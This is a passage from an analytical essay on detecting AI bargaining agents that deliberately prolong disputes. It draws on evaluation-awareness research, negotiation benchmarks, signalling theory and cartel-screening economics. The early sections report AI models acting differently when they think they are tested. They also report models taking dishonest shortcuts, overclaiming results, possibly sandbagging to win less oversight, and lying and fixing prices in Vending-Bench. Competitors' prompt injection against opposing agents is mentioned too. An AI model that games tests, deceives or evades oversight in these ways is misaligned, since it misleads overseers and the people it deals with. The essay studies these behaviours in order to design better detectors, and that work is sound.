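This seems to be because many models guessed wrong about the purpose of the test, which was to see whether they would respect warnings. Models that worked this out succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs. Those that thought the test was about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, succeeded in only 22.8 percent, presumably because they had reason to ignore warnings they took for planted instructions.

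These two percentages don't prove that the guess caused the result, because the runs in which a model guessed correctly may have contained clearer warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also tested what happened when they gave models this information directly. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success, but naming the correct objective raised its success substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This is much better evidence that beliefs about the objective affect behaviour.

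The study is limited because Hsu and Arnesen could match test situations with real ones only approximately, and they tested only six models, all from one company. The test was still useful, because models that did better in it also tended to do better in real use, as OpenAI notes in its later summary.

If an agent guesses wrong about what a test measures, a prolongation detector could flag an honest agent or miss one that is deliberately prolonging a conflict. Suppose the platform stages a dispute to see whether an honest retailer's agent will settle. If the agent thinks the platform is measuring how well it bargains, it may hold out for a much better price than it would normally demand, and get flagged.

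A prolonger could also pass if it mistakes the warehouse's guarantee of cheap storage for a test of whether an opponent can manipulate it, and so holds firm.

### When awareness changes conduct

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested whether a single sentence would stop an AI agent from cheating. The experiment used a coding environment built to tempt agents into a dishonest shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

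Hsu and Arnesen, by contrast, found that telling a model about an evaluation changed little. But peralice's line also mentioned behaviour, which strongly hinted at what the benchmark was measuring. The two results are consistent if models respond mainly to what they think an evaluator wants. Differences in the models and tasks could also explain the gap, and peralice calls the finding very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work in a single environment.

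Fable 5.2 behaved unusually well in other environments built to tempt it, even without the extra line. It cheated about 10 percent of the time on average across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. In some of the remaining cases, Fable described its solution using slightly different numbers from those in its code. The difference mattered, although these cases at first looked like grader mistakes. Fable also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. In peralice's estimate, it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5.

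An agent with that pattern would be a serious problem for someone testing for prolongation, because it could settle promptly in a staged dispute with an obvious temptation to stall and still stall in a real one.

Recognising a test doesn't always change behaviour in the same direction. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports Anthropic's 2025 finding that the model generally behaved "unusually well" once it recognised a test. When researchers dampened the internal activity linked to that recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent cause, that noticing a test reminded the model of its ethical principles. OpenAI's six models, by contrast, did worse in the test than in real use.

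Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but otherwise behaved as well as the normal version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do.

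Awareness of being observed made some models more careful and others less careful, so a tester can't correct the results by assuming that agents behave somewhat better under observation. The tester would need to know which kind of model they were testing.

Developers don't always publish how test awareness affects a model's behaviour. Based on readings of the model's internal activity, Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, but without such an estimate, outsiders can't tell how well that works.

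Kumari also mentions that a model may change its conduct because a poor result could benefit it. According to Anthropic's report, a model might deliberately do badly in an assessment so that the company would release it or watch it less closely. This resembles deliberate prolongation because a weak performance and a strategic one can look the same from outside. But Anthropic describes this as a possibility in tests of dangerous abilities, not negotiations.

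### How well AI agents bargain

An agent must also bargain competently to pass for a hard bargainer. It would imitate one poorly if it misunderstood the other side's offers or forgot its own.

Current models probably negotiate well enough to imitate hard bargaining. *PieArena* (2026) had AI agents negotiate in scenarios from an MBA course at an elite business school. GPT-5 did as well as or better than the students, who had spent a semester learning to negotiate and had been coached just before the exercise. Extra software for planning moves helped weaker models a great deal but the strongest ones only a little, which suggests that the strongest didn't need it.

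The largest experiment came from a competition organised by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between those agents (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). Warm agents, which expressed gratitude, stayed positive and asked questions, reached more deals and also did better on the other main measures. Dominant agents were particularly good at winning a larger share of the value.

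Longer conversations in the competition more often ended without a deal. The competition scored agents on the outcomes they negotiated and didn't reward them for delay, so long, fruitless talks must also be common among agents that want to settle. A detector that counts messages would therefore flag troubled negotiations whether or not an agent was deliberately prolonging them.

The finding about warmth is also a problem for detectors. Courtesy and questions are associated with successful deals, so a detector that learns from past negotiations could treat them as signs of good faith. But an owner can make an agent courteous and have it ask questions by adding a sentence to its instructions. The agent could then keep politely asking for clarification for as long as the other side answered.

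Some competitors used tactics that have no real equivalent among people, such as prompt injection against the opposing agent, or having their own agent reason at length before each reply while concealing its strategy. Concealment is part of ordinary hard bargaining, but its use here shows that an agent's owner can influence what the other side sees without changing the underlying model.

Like the selling agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied, other bargaining agents make misleading claims. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compared human negotiators with four language models, found that the models occasionally used deception, including made-up alternatives. In the warehouse dispute, the equivalent would be the retailer's agent inventing a cheaper offer from another storage company.

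Lying about having another offer is bad conduct, but it isn't evidence that an agent is prolonging the conflict. Agents usually bluff this way to make the other side concede quickly. If the detector added points for every false statement, it would flag many agents that were trying hard to reach a deal, and it could miss an agent that prolonged the conflict using only true statements. The second retailer, for example, could stall for weeks by asking for receipts, without saying anything false.

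*When LLM Agents Negotiate* comes closest to the third step of any evidence on bargaining. Some of its buying agents posed as a different kind of buyer, but they had no detector to avoid.

### No single picture of honest bargaining

A detector compares each agent with a baseline for honest hard bargaining, which is difficult to establish for AI agents. *LLM Rationalis?* found that people adjusted their offers smoothly to the situation and to what they learned about the other side. The language models tended to start at one end of the range of possible deals and aim for a fixed point, regardless of how strong their position was.

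An operator who built a detector from disputes between people could therefore mistake an ordinary AI agent for a prolonger, because the agent would look rigid even if it was trying to settle. Collecting disputes between AI agents seems to be the remedy, but the agents don't all bargain alike. *PieArena* found large differences between models in how often they deceived, how accurately they calculated, how well they followed instructions and what reputation they earned. Even agents with similar results could differ a lot in these respects.

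An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all honest agents run on a model that concedes an average of 4 points a round, and half on a model that concedes 2. As before, each agent's average over 16 rounds varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The operator can set one threshold for all agents or a separate one for each model, and either way accepts flagging 5 percent of honest agents.

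| Agent | Flagged with one threshold | Flagged with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, faster model | 0% | 5% |
| Honest, slower model | 10% | 5% |
| Prolonger on the faster model, conceding 2 points | 10% | 99% |
| Prolonger on the slower model, conceding 1 point | 76% | 64% |

With one threshold for both models, all the false positives are companies that use the slower model. A prolonger that uses the faster model can halve its concessions and look no more suspicious than those companies. Setting a separate threshold for each model catches this prolonger almost every time, but does slightly worse against one that uses the slower model.

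But separate thresholds work only if the operator knows which model each agent runs on. A prolonger would gain by claiming to use the slower model, or by switching to it. The operator might be able to check the claim from the agent's writing style, since Li and colleagues found that a model's style affected how real its transcripts looked to every judge. That finding doesn't show that style can identify a model reliably, especially when the model's owner can ask it to write differently.

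Prompts also affect how an agent bargains, so two companies can get very different conduct from the same model. In the MIT competition, agents ranged from warm to dominant because of the prompts people wrote for them. If the operator tried to set a separate threshold for every combination of model and prompt, it would soon have too few disputes in each group to do so. It could ask companies to submit their agents for testing in advance, but that brings back the problem of agents that recognise a test.

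Evidence about how agents bargain also goes out of date. When a company replaces its agent's model, the agent may suddenly become much more or less flexible for reasons unrelated to the dispute. The operator's records of 2,000 old disputes would then describe agents that are no longer in use. An unexplained change in conduct halfway through a negotiation would be suspicious in a person, but in an AI agent it may only be the result of a model update.

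### Keeping up the imitation

An agent might recognise a test and adjust its conduct for one decision, but a dispute involves many. Hsu and Arnesen used long tasks, but they scored how the agent responded when it came across a warning. In peralice's experiment, the agent either took a shortcut or didn't. Neither study required an agent to keep up a false impression in front of an opponent watching for inconsistencies.

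The nearest evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, in which an AI agent runs a vending machine company for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as possible. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the safety documents for those two models, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than earlier models, partly by lying, fixing prices and exploiting its partners. The model promised one customer a $3.50 refund, then considered not paying it because "every dollar counts".

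This shows that an agent can pursue profit at other people's expense through a long series of dealings, but not that it can hide what it is doing. The refund would have exposed it to any customer who checked.

Some imitations are harder to keep up than others. An agent that pads its opening demand makes one unusual move and can then concede at a normal rate. Posing as a retailer that can't afford more than $66,000 is harder, because everything the agent says about its budget, other suppliers and plans has to fit that limit.

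Suppose a prolonger with such a story has a 2 percent chance in each round of writing something that contradicts it. Over 16 rounds, the chance of at least one contradiction is 28 percent. Over 100 rounds, it is 87 percent. The prolonger needs a long dispute to make money, but a longer dispute makes a contradiction more likely. It can lower the risk by writing less, but it will be less convincing if it gives few reasons for its position.

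A contradiction isn't proof, although it is counted as proof in these figures. Honest agents also contradict themselves, through simple errors or because their owner's circumstances have changed. But unlike the record of offers alone, a contradiction gives the investigator something to check, as the hospital's retreat on arbitration did.

Evaluation awareness may also be hard to maintain. In most but not all test runs, OpenAI's models mentioned that they were being evaluated, and they sometimes suspected a test in real use. An agent that handles each week's messages in a fresh session and keeps no notes about its suspicions could treat the same dispute as a test one week, conceding quickly, and as real the next, conceding hardly at all. Keeping notes could prevent this inconsistency, but the notes might later reveal the agent's reasons.

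The longer a staged dispute lasts, the more chances the agent has to notice that it is staged. A ten-week dispute needs invoices, storage records and replies that are all consistent, and OpenAI already finds it difficult to keep simulated tool responses consistent in much shorter tasks. An agent that believes the dispute is real on the first day may therefore have worked out by the third week that it is staged.

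## Tests that make imitation costly

Even if testers can't keep secret what a detector measures, they may still be able to make an agent that is deliberately prolonging a conflict give up more to imitate hard bargaining than it would gain by passing the test.

The theory goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), where the signal is education. In one example, an employer can't tell which applicants will produce 2 units and which only 1, but it can see how much education they have. An education of y units costs the weaker applicants y and the stronger ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises pay by 1, so it isn't worth the cost to the weaker applicants if y* is above 1, but it is to the stronger ones if y* is below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example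 makes nobody more productive.

A signal can therefore separate honest bargainers from prolongers if sending it costs a prolonger more than passing is worth and costs an honest bargainer less. Silence fails this condition in the warehouse dispute because the prolonger profits from it. Moves that bring a settlement closer work better. Suppose that shortening the dispute by a week costs the prolonger $4,000 in storage savings and an honest retailer $1,000 in bargaining advantage, and that avoiding a flag is worth $10,000 to either. If the platform requires moves that shorten the dispute by three weeks, the prolonger would have to give up $12,000 and won't do it, while the honest retailer gives up $3,000 and passes.

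Demanding nine weeks would cost the honest retailer $9,000 and would not separate the two any better. Spence found the same with education, where raising y* within the range only makes the stronger applicants spend more. If the two groups are equally large, even the stronger applicants would prefer to have no signal, since the employer would then pay everyone 1.5. Spence also describes equilibria in which everyone meets a requirement that conveys no information, and attending thirty bargaining sessions could easily become such a requirement.

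### A standard above the line

Parties to real disputes don't divide neatly into two types. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out the best test when parties differ by degree and can falsify the test's inputs. Their main example is car emissions, where manufacturers installed software that made cars run cleaner during official tests.

The model has three players. A designer chooses and announces a test. An agent has a state, s, which the test is meant to reveal, and can covertly make it look like a different state, t. A receiver sees the result and decides whether to approve the agent. Approval is worth s to the receiver, who therefore wants to approve positive states and reject negative ones. It is worth 1 to the agent whatever its state. Falsifying s as t costs the agent γc(t|s), where c increases with the distance between the two states and γ sets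 the overall level of cost. The designer wants to maximize the receiver's payoff.

In a dispute, s can represent a party's real willingness to settle. It ranges from −1, for a party determined to keep the dispute going, to 1, for a party that would sign almost anything today. An honest hard bargainer has an s above 0, perhaps only slightly. The platform operator designs the test, and an arbitrator decides whom to flag. A party falsifies s by bargaining like a party with a different willingness to settle.

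The obvious test passes everyone who appears to be at 0 or above, but then a party slightly below 0 needs only a slight pretence. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best test sets a standard ŝ above 0. A party that appears to be at ŝ or higher passes with probability p. One that appears to be at a lower point t passes with probability

max{0, p − γc(ŝ|t)}

Under this formula, each party gets just enough to keep it from pretending. Whatever the test, a party at s can imitate one at ŝ and get a payoff of p − γc(ŝ|s). If acting naturally gave it less than that, it would imitate and pass with the full probability p. The receiver does better by occasionally letting it through when it acts naturally.

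Willing parties between 0 and ŝ are also indifferent between acting naturally and climbing to the standard. The receiver wants them to climb, because then they pass as often as anyone. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that the best test requires it. They assume that indifferent parties do what the receiver prefers, though the designer can give willing parties a definite reason to climb by lowering their chance of passing if they stay below the standard.

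The standard should be the highest state that a party at 0 would still find worth reaching. Formally, the standard ŝ is the largest state s for which γc(s|0) ≤ 1, or the top of the scale if every state qualifies.

### Expensive and cheap imitation

Suppose that willingness is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and that c is the distance between two points. The average willingness is then 0, for which the theorem gives p = 1. Suppose also that moving one full point along the scale costs $20,000 and avoiding a flag is worth $10,000. The cost is twice the value of avoiding a flag, so γ is 2.

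A party at 0 will then pay for a climb of at most 0.5, because 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the standard is 0.5. A party at −0.1 would have to climb 0.6, which costs $12,000 for a benefit of $10,000. As a result, every willing party passes and no unwilling party attempts the test. A plain cut-off at 0.5 works equally well here, for the same reason that the school in the strategic classification example could ask for 160 books to find the families with 100.

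Suppose the platform raises its penalty, so that avoiding a flag is worth $25,000. Imitation costs the same as before but is worth more, so γ falls to 0.8. Deterring every party below 0 would require a standard of 1.25, but no party can look more willing than 1. With the standard at 1, a party at −0.1 could reach it for 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, and gain 0.12. The best test therefore passes this party with probability 0.12 when it acts naturally. That probability falls to zero for parties at −0.25 and below.

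Clearing a party 12 times in 100 when its own conduct shows that it doesn't want to settle is better than the alternatives in the table, even though it seems perverse. All willing parties pass in every case.

| Test | Unwilling parties that pass, γ = 2 | Unwilling parties that pass, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Cut-off at the raised standard | 0% | 25% |
| Raised standard with some chance of passing below it | 0% | 2.5% |

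A platform could carry out the third test by randomly choosing which low-scoring parties to investigate, but a labour board seems unlikely to do the same.

The same test is best whenever the average willingness is zero or higher, not only when half of all parties are unwilling, so it would also suit a platform with only a few prolongers. If most parties are unwilling and imitation is easy, the best test has to fail some willing parties too. Suppose 80 percent of parties are spread evenly below 0 and 20 percent evenly above it, and γ is 0.4. By the theorem, p is then 0.6, so four in ten willing parties get flagged even though they do everything the test requires.

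The theorem assumes that faking a large distance in one step costs no more than faking it in two, which may not hold for bargaining agents. A cost equal to the distance faked satisfies this exactly. But small exaggerations may cost disproportionately little, as Björkegren and colleagues assumed for phone use in Kenya. Parties below the standard would then all exaggerate a little to improve their chances, and the test would pass more unwilling parties than its designer intended.

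### When imitation is free

The receiver learns nothing from a test if parties can imitate at no cost and without being observed. Every party, whether or not it is willing to settle, would adopt the conduct most likely to pass, so all would have the same chance of passing. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the receiver then acts as it would without a test, approving everyone if the average party is worth approving and rejecting everyone otherwise.

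This applies almost exactly to measures that AI agents can satisfy with almost no effort, such as politeness and prompt replies. Adding more of them doesn't help, because satisfying ten of them still takes almost no effort.

The result also explains when the statistical limit on detectors matters in practice, because a prolonger will imitate honest parties perfectly only if the burden of doing so is small enough.

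### When the tester can see the imitation

Perez-Richet and Skreta then suppose that the receiver can observe how the agent falsifies but still can't observe its true state. A test can then be informative even if falsification is free, but it needs more than two grades.

In a hypothetical case, a vendor's AI agents bargain for 100 clients, 30 of them willing to settle and 70 unwilling. An arbitrator gains as much by clearing a willing client as it loses by clearing an unwilling one. It can't tell which clients are willing, but it can read the vendor's instructions and see how many unwilling clients' agents imitate those of willing clients.

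If the test has only a pass grade and a fail grade, the vendor has 30 of the 70 unwilling clients' agents imitate willing ones. The pass grade then contains 30 willing and 30 unwilling clients' agents. The arbitrator knows this, but it breaks even by clearing all 60, so it has no reason not to clear them and gains nothing from the test.

In a version with a middle grade, the test gives willing clients the top grade two thirds of the time and the middle grade otherwise. It gives unwilling clients the middle grade one time in seven and the bottom grade otherwise.

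| | Top | Middle | Bottom | Clients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing clients, no imitation | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Unwilling clients, no imitation | 0 | 10 | 60 | 10 |

The middle grade is balanced so that the arbitrator just breaks even by clearing the clients who get it. If even one unwilling client's agent imitates, that agent becomes more likely to get the middle grade, and unwilling clients will on average outnumber willing ones there. The arbitrator sees the imitation and stops clearing anyone with that grade. The vendor's best response is to have 30 agents imitate, 20 of which get the top grade. With the 20 willing clients already there, 40 clients are cleared, as many as without imitation. The vendor gains nothing by cheating, and the arbitrator clears 10 unwilling clients instead of 30.

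Perez-Richet and Skreta call this loss of a grade's value "devaluation". In the two-state version of their model, the best test uses a continuous range of grades and gives the receiver at least half the value of perfect information, even when falsification is free.

The threat works because the vendor has willing clients who would lose the middle grade. It wouldn't work on a company that has only one dispute and already knows it wants to prolong it, because that company has no other clients to protect. The model also assumes that the receiver observes falsification perfectly. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect devaluation to work with imperfect detection too, but they don't model it. Reading a vendor's instructions would also miss habits an agent picked up in training.

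A simpler policy would flag every party whose agent falsifies. This would sort the parties perfectly if the arbitrator could commit to it. But the arbitrator may find that commitment hard to keep, because it would have to punish parties it believes are willing to settle.

### What honest parties pay

When the receiver can't see falsification, a raised standard works only because willing parties make an effort to reach it. With γ at 2 and the standard at 0.5, an honest party at 0.1 spends $8,000 to avoid a flag that would cost it $10,000, while one at 0.5 or above spends nothing. The honest parties that look most like prolongers therefore spend the most, and these are the hard bargainers the detector was supposed to avoid flagging.

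The next table varies the penalty while the cost of moving one point along the scale stays at $20,000.

| Value of avoiding a flag | γ | Standard | Unwilling parties that pass | Average cost to a willing party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 4 | 0.25 | 0% | $625 |
| $10,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | $2,500 |
| $20,000 | 1 | 1 | 0% | $10,000 |
| $25,000 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.5% | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 40% | $10,000 |

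Heavier penalties make this test more expensive for honest parties and eventually less accurate. But the model treats each party's willingness as fixed, so it leaves out anyone whom a heavy penalty would persuade to stop prolonging the dispute. A platform has to weigh that deterrent effect against the losses in the table. A platform that raises the fine every time a prolonger goes undetected could easily make its detector worse.

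Making imitation more expensive seems like a better remedy, but it doesn't always reduce the burden. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, study signals for which the reward rises continuously with how good a party appears to be. In their main case, the share of the gain that honest signallers use up is

β/(β + σ)

where β measures how steeply the reward rises with apparent quality, and σ how quickly the cost of signalling falls with real quality. In the textbook example both are 1, so signalling consumes half the gain. A harder test doesn't change this share. Each unit of the signal costs more, but parties buy fewer units, and the two effects cancel out.

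In the warehouse example, by contrast, doubling γ from 1 to 2 halves the share that willing parties spend, from 50 to 25 percent of the value of passing. The difference comes from what parties would do if nobody were judging them. In Frankel and Kartik's model, everyone would send no signal, so a good party has to spend something on a signal to stand out. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, willing parties already behave differently from unwilling ones, and many pass without trying. An operator should therefore look for measures on which honest parties differ from prolongers before anyone tries to pass.

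Ranking parties against one another is especially wasteful. In a simple version of Frankel and Kartik's model where N parties compete for one prize, they waste (N − 1)/N of the gain, or 90 percent with ten parties. A platform that rewarded only its most cooperative bargainer each month would waste far more effort than one that applied a fixed standard.

Some of the money honest parties pay in a dispute goes to the other side, so it isn't wasted. If the retailer raises its offer by $3,000 to look more willing, the warehouse gains $3,000, whereas money the retailer spends on documenting its position benefits only its lawyers. The prospect of a higher offer gives the warehouse a reason to support a strict standard, and perhaps to complain about prolongation, even if it thinks the retailer is honest.

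A weaker party may be unable to pay at all. The model assumes that anyone will make the effort to pass if passing is worth more than the effort, but a small retailer that is short of cash can't raise its offer by $8,000 even if doing so would save it $10,000 later.

### When some parties are better at passing

So far, imitation has cost every party the same. Suppose instead that moving one point along the scale costs a large company with a skilled agent as much as passing is worth, so its γ is 1, and costs a small company with a clumsy agent four times as much. With a plain cut-off, the large company can move up to a full point and the small one only a quarter of a point, so no single cut-off works for both.

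| Cut-off | Unwilling large companies that pass | Willing small companies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 75% |

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes the general problem. Like the phone users in Kenya, the agents in its model differ both in their natural action, what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability. As the stakes rise, an agent's behavior reveals more about its gaming ability and less about its natural action. If the penalty is large enough, a prolongation detector could mostly measure which company bought the agent that is better at gaming it.

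A companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), suggests giving such a measure less weight than the data seem to justify. Suppose an operator estimates willingness by multiplying a party's score by β and adding a constant. Each party raises its score in proportion to β and to its own gaming ability. If natural scores and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and the score responds one for one, the expected squared error is

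(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from giving the score too little weight, and the second is the noise from gaming. A naive operator sets β at 1 because the scores were perfectly accurate before they had consequences. The error is then 1, the same as if the operator had ignored the scores. Refitting until the rule is stable brings β to about 0.68 and the error to 0.32. The error is lowest, at 0.29, when β is about 0.59.

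That last improvement is small and may be hard for an operator to keep. When β is 0.59, parties game less and the scores become more reliable. An operator that reanalyzes the data will then conclude that β should be raised to 0.74, but doing so brings the gaming back.

Perez-Richet and Skreta recommend a stricter standard, while Frankel and Kartik recommend a weaker response to the same kind of evidence. Perez-Richet and Skreta's model assumes that everyone has the same publicly known cost of falsifying, so a high standard keeps out those unwilling to bear it. In Frankel and Kartik's model, skill varies, so a stronger response also rewards skill, which the operator doesn't care about. If companies' agents differ greatly in quality, Frankel and Kartik's advice is probably safer.

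*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar students who took the same Brazilian standardised test either for school accountability, with little at stake for them, or for admission to top universities. The score gap between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, which fits with wealthier students preparing for the test. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at college.

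One plausible reason is that whatever helps a student prepare for an exam also helps at college. Frankel and Kartik's advice can reverse when the observer cares enough about the ability to game a test for its own sake. But skill at passing a prolongation detector doesn't show that a company wants to settle, and a company that gains from delay has more reason to buy that skill. The wider gap between rich and poor seems more likely than the better predictions to carry over to disputes.

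The operator could set a lower standard for small companies but, as with separate thresholds for each model, it would have to know which companies need one. Separate standards can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Spence describes men and women with identical abilities and education costs, for whom employers settle on education requirements of 1.1 and 1.9. Both requirements sort applicants perfectly, so the employers never see evidence that the group held to 1.9 is getting more education than it needs.

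AI could reduce these differences in skill if small companies can buy the same bargaining agent as large ones. An honest small retailer would find it easier to meet the standard, but so would anyone who used the agent to prolong a conflict deliberately.

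## Audits that ask whether conduct fits an honest bargaining position

Raising the standard makes some honest parties spend money to meet it. Economists who study cartels have looked for tests that an honest firm passes by pursuing its own interests.

Competition authorities have much the same problem as a platform trying to detect prolongation. In a typical construction cartel, the members decide which firm will win a public contract. That firm bids high and the others bid higher. The auction looks competitive because honest firms also bid high and lose.

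American courts usually want evidence that sellers expressly agreed to fix prices. But pricing algorithms may arrive at high prices without any agreement, and courts can't directly observe the sellers' intentions. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) therefore propose checking whether a seller's prices would have been competitive under some plausible set of costs and beliefs. If so, they count the prices as "plausible non-collusion", even if the seller's real costs were different.

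The equivalent in bargaining is to check whether any honest reservation value would explain an agent's offers, regardless of the agent's motives. This check clears every record that an honest party could have produced and flags the rest. Some agents that deliberately prolong conflict will pass, but an honest party doesn't have to depend on the investigator's view of its motives, as the hospital did.

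A seller might flip a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or an honest one. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) would clear the seller whenever the coin selected the honest algorithm, even if the auditor knew about the coin. They judge only what the seller did, and they show that observable data can't support a judgement about the algorithm itself.

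### A screen that held a cartel together

A badly designed test can make collusion easier. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, show this with a model of firms that bid repeatedly for contracts. Each contract goes to the lowest bidder, who receives the price it bid. (Ortner's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) still lists the study as a working paper.)

Suppose two firms compete for contracts that each pay at most $100,000, and the work costs them nothing. Each firm values a profit on the next contract at 40 percent of the same profit today. If both always bid $100,000, each wins half the time. Staying in this cartel is then worth $83,333 to each firm, with $50,000 from the current contract and $33,333 from later ones. A firm that bids slightly less wins almost $100,000 at once, so neither can trust the other, and competition drives the price down to zero.

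Now the authority announces that it will review the bids on a certain date and penalise both firms if the winning price has shifted abruptly. This is a common way to look for cartels, because prices often jump or drop when one forms or collapses. But each firm can threaten to bid zero as soon as the other undercuts it. The price would then collapse, and both would fail the review. If the penalty is large enough, neither firm dares to undercut, so the cartel survives until the review and passes it.

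A dispute platform could make a similar mistake by penalising whoever breaks off talks. If the warehouse realised the retailer was stalling, it would want to go to arbitration, but the penalty might keep it in the talks while the retailer saved another $4,000 a week.

### What makes a test safe

Ortner and colleagues call a firm competitive if it always makes the bid that is best for it in the current auction, given what it knows and how the others bid. A test is "asymptotically safe" if a competitive firm passes with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of auctions grows. This must hold in every economic environment the authority considers possible, even if all the other firms are colluding.

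The last requirement prevents a cartel from using the test to punish its members. In the example, a firm that undercuts its partner fails the test because of what the partner does next. If the test is safe, the firm can leave the cartel, bid in its own interest and expect to pass. Ortner and colleagues prove that, with a long enough record, safe tests don't significantly add to the ways firms can collude, and they place almost no burden on competitive firms.

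Several measures that a dispute platform might use are not safe in this sense. The length of the talks and the remaining gap both depend partly on the other side, and an honest party with little room to move may fail a test based on average concessions.

An authority can still use an unsafe test to choose which cases to examine. The combination is safe if the authority flags a firm only when the firm also fails a safe test. The authority can also safely flag a firm that fails either of two safe tests. A platform could similarly pick out disputes with small concessions and then flag only those in which no honest bargaining position explains the conduct.

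Failing a safe test is stronger evidence than looking suspicious. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that conduct merely consistent with collusion isn't enough for a court to hear a case. Ortner and colleagues suggest that failing a safe test could be enough, because honest competition can't explain the failure.

Passing, however, is weak evidence of a firm's honesty. Cartels that survive a safe test will adapt to it, so in equilibrium it should hardly ever flag anyone. The test can still do some good by forcing cartels to give up profit. In one case that Ortner and colleagues analyse, two identical firms collude most profitably by both bidding the maximum price every time, which produces constant ties. Competitive firms' bids should rarely be so close. If preparing a bid costs at least 2 percent of the maximum price, a firm won't bid without a profit margin of at least that much. It would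 then be willing to cut its price by 0.1 percent to win auctions it would otherwise narrowly lose, so a competitive firm loses by less than 0.1 percent of the maximum price in at most one auction in 20.

A test that flags firms with many more near-ties than this is therefore safe. To pass it, the two firms must sometimes bid below the maximum. If they were barely patient enough to collude before, the lost profit makes the cartel collapse.

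### The missing bids

Japanese auctions show the opposite pattern, with too few near-ties. In *Data Driven Regulation*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2018) examined about 90,000 auctions for national construction projects held between 2001 and 2006. They found that there tended to be a gap between the winning bid and the next one, and that very few firms won or lost by a tiny margin.

A wide gap above the winning bids is suspicious because a firm could have charged slightly more and lost hardly any auctions. If a firm could raise all its bids by 1 percent and lose fewer than about one in 100 of the auctions it had been winning, it would earn more by doing so, whatever its costs, so a competitive firm would raise them. The published version, *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022), states that only extreme forms of the pattern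 rule out competition.

The gap also seems to track collusion in practice. Chassang and colleagues' 2018 draft covers four groups of firms that the Japanese competition authority investigated. In three of them, the gap disappeared once the investigation began. The firms in the fourth group at first denied the accusations and went on colluding for some time.

Ortner and colleagues suggest that cartels may have created the gap to avoid detection. Authorities often look for bids that are unusually close together, so a cartel might tell its designated losers to keep their bids away from the winning bid. About 400 auctions in the city of Tsuchiura fit this explanation, since they had few near-ties and few winning bids close to the maximum price. If this explanation is right, the firms failed one safe test, the check for missing bids, by trying to pass another.

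But firms may leave the gap for reasons unrelated to detection. *Complementary Bidding and the Collusive Arrangement* (2025) finds both clusters of bids and a gap around the winning bid in an actual procurement cartel. Its members testified that both arise naturally when some firms submit bids they intend to lose. A designated loser may leave a margin to avoid winning by accident. The gap is therefore better evidence of collusion than of adaptation.

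### Letters to 107 construction firms

*A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2024) provides more direct evidence of adaptation. Kawai and Nakabayashi told Japanese construction firms that a test had found signs of collusion in their bids, and explained how the test worked.

The firms bid in auctions where the highest ratio of quality to price won. When two honest bids almost tie, either firm could just as easily have won, so narrow winners and narrow losers should bid the same price on average. In a cartel, a low-quality firm sometimes has to win, and its higher-quality partners must bid much higher prices to lose, so much higher prices among narrow losers are a sign of collusion.

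Kawai and Nakabayashi tested more than 4,000 firms and identified 240 that they were confident had not bid competitively. In February 2019 they wrote to 107 of these, randomly selecting groups of firms that often bid together. Each letter described the test, showed how a known cartel member had failed it, and presented the firm's own results.

| Strength of the evidence against competition (t-statistic) | Before the letters | After the letters |
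|---|---|---|
| Firms that received a letter | 8.25 | 1.56 |
| Firms that did not | 5.80 | 5.66 |

These figures come from Kawai and Nakabayashi's 2023 draft. The researchers had used a cut-off of 1.65 when they first screened the firms, so the firms that received letters would now pass as a group. The result of a second test, which compared the scores of firms with similar prices, didn't change significantly.

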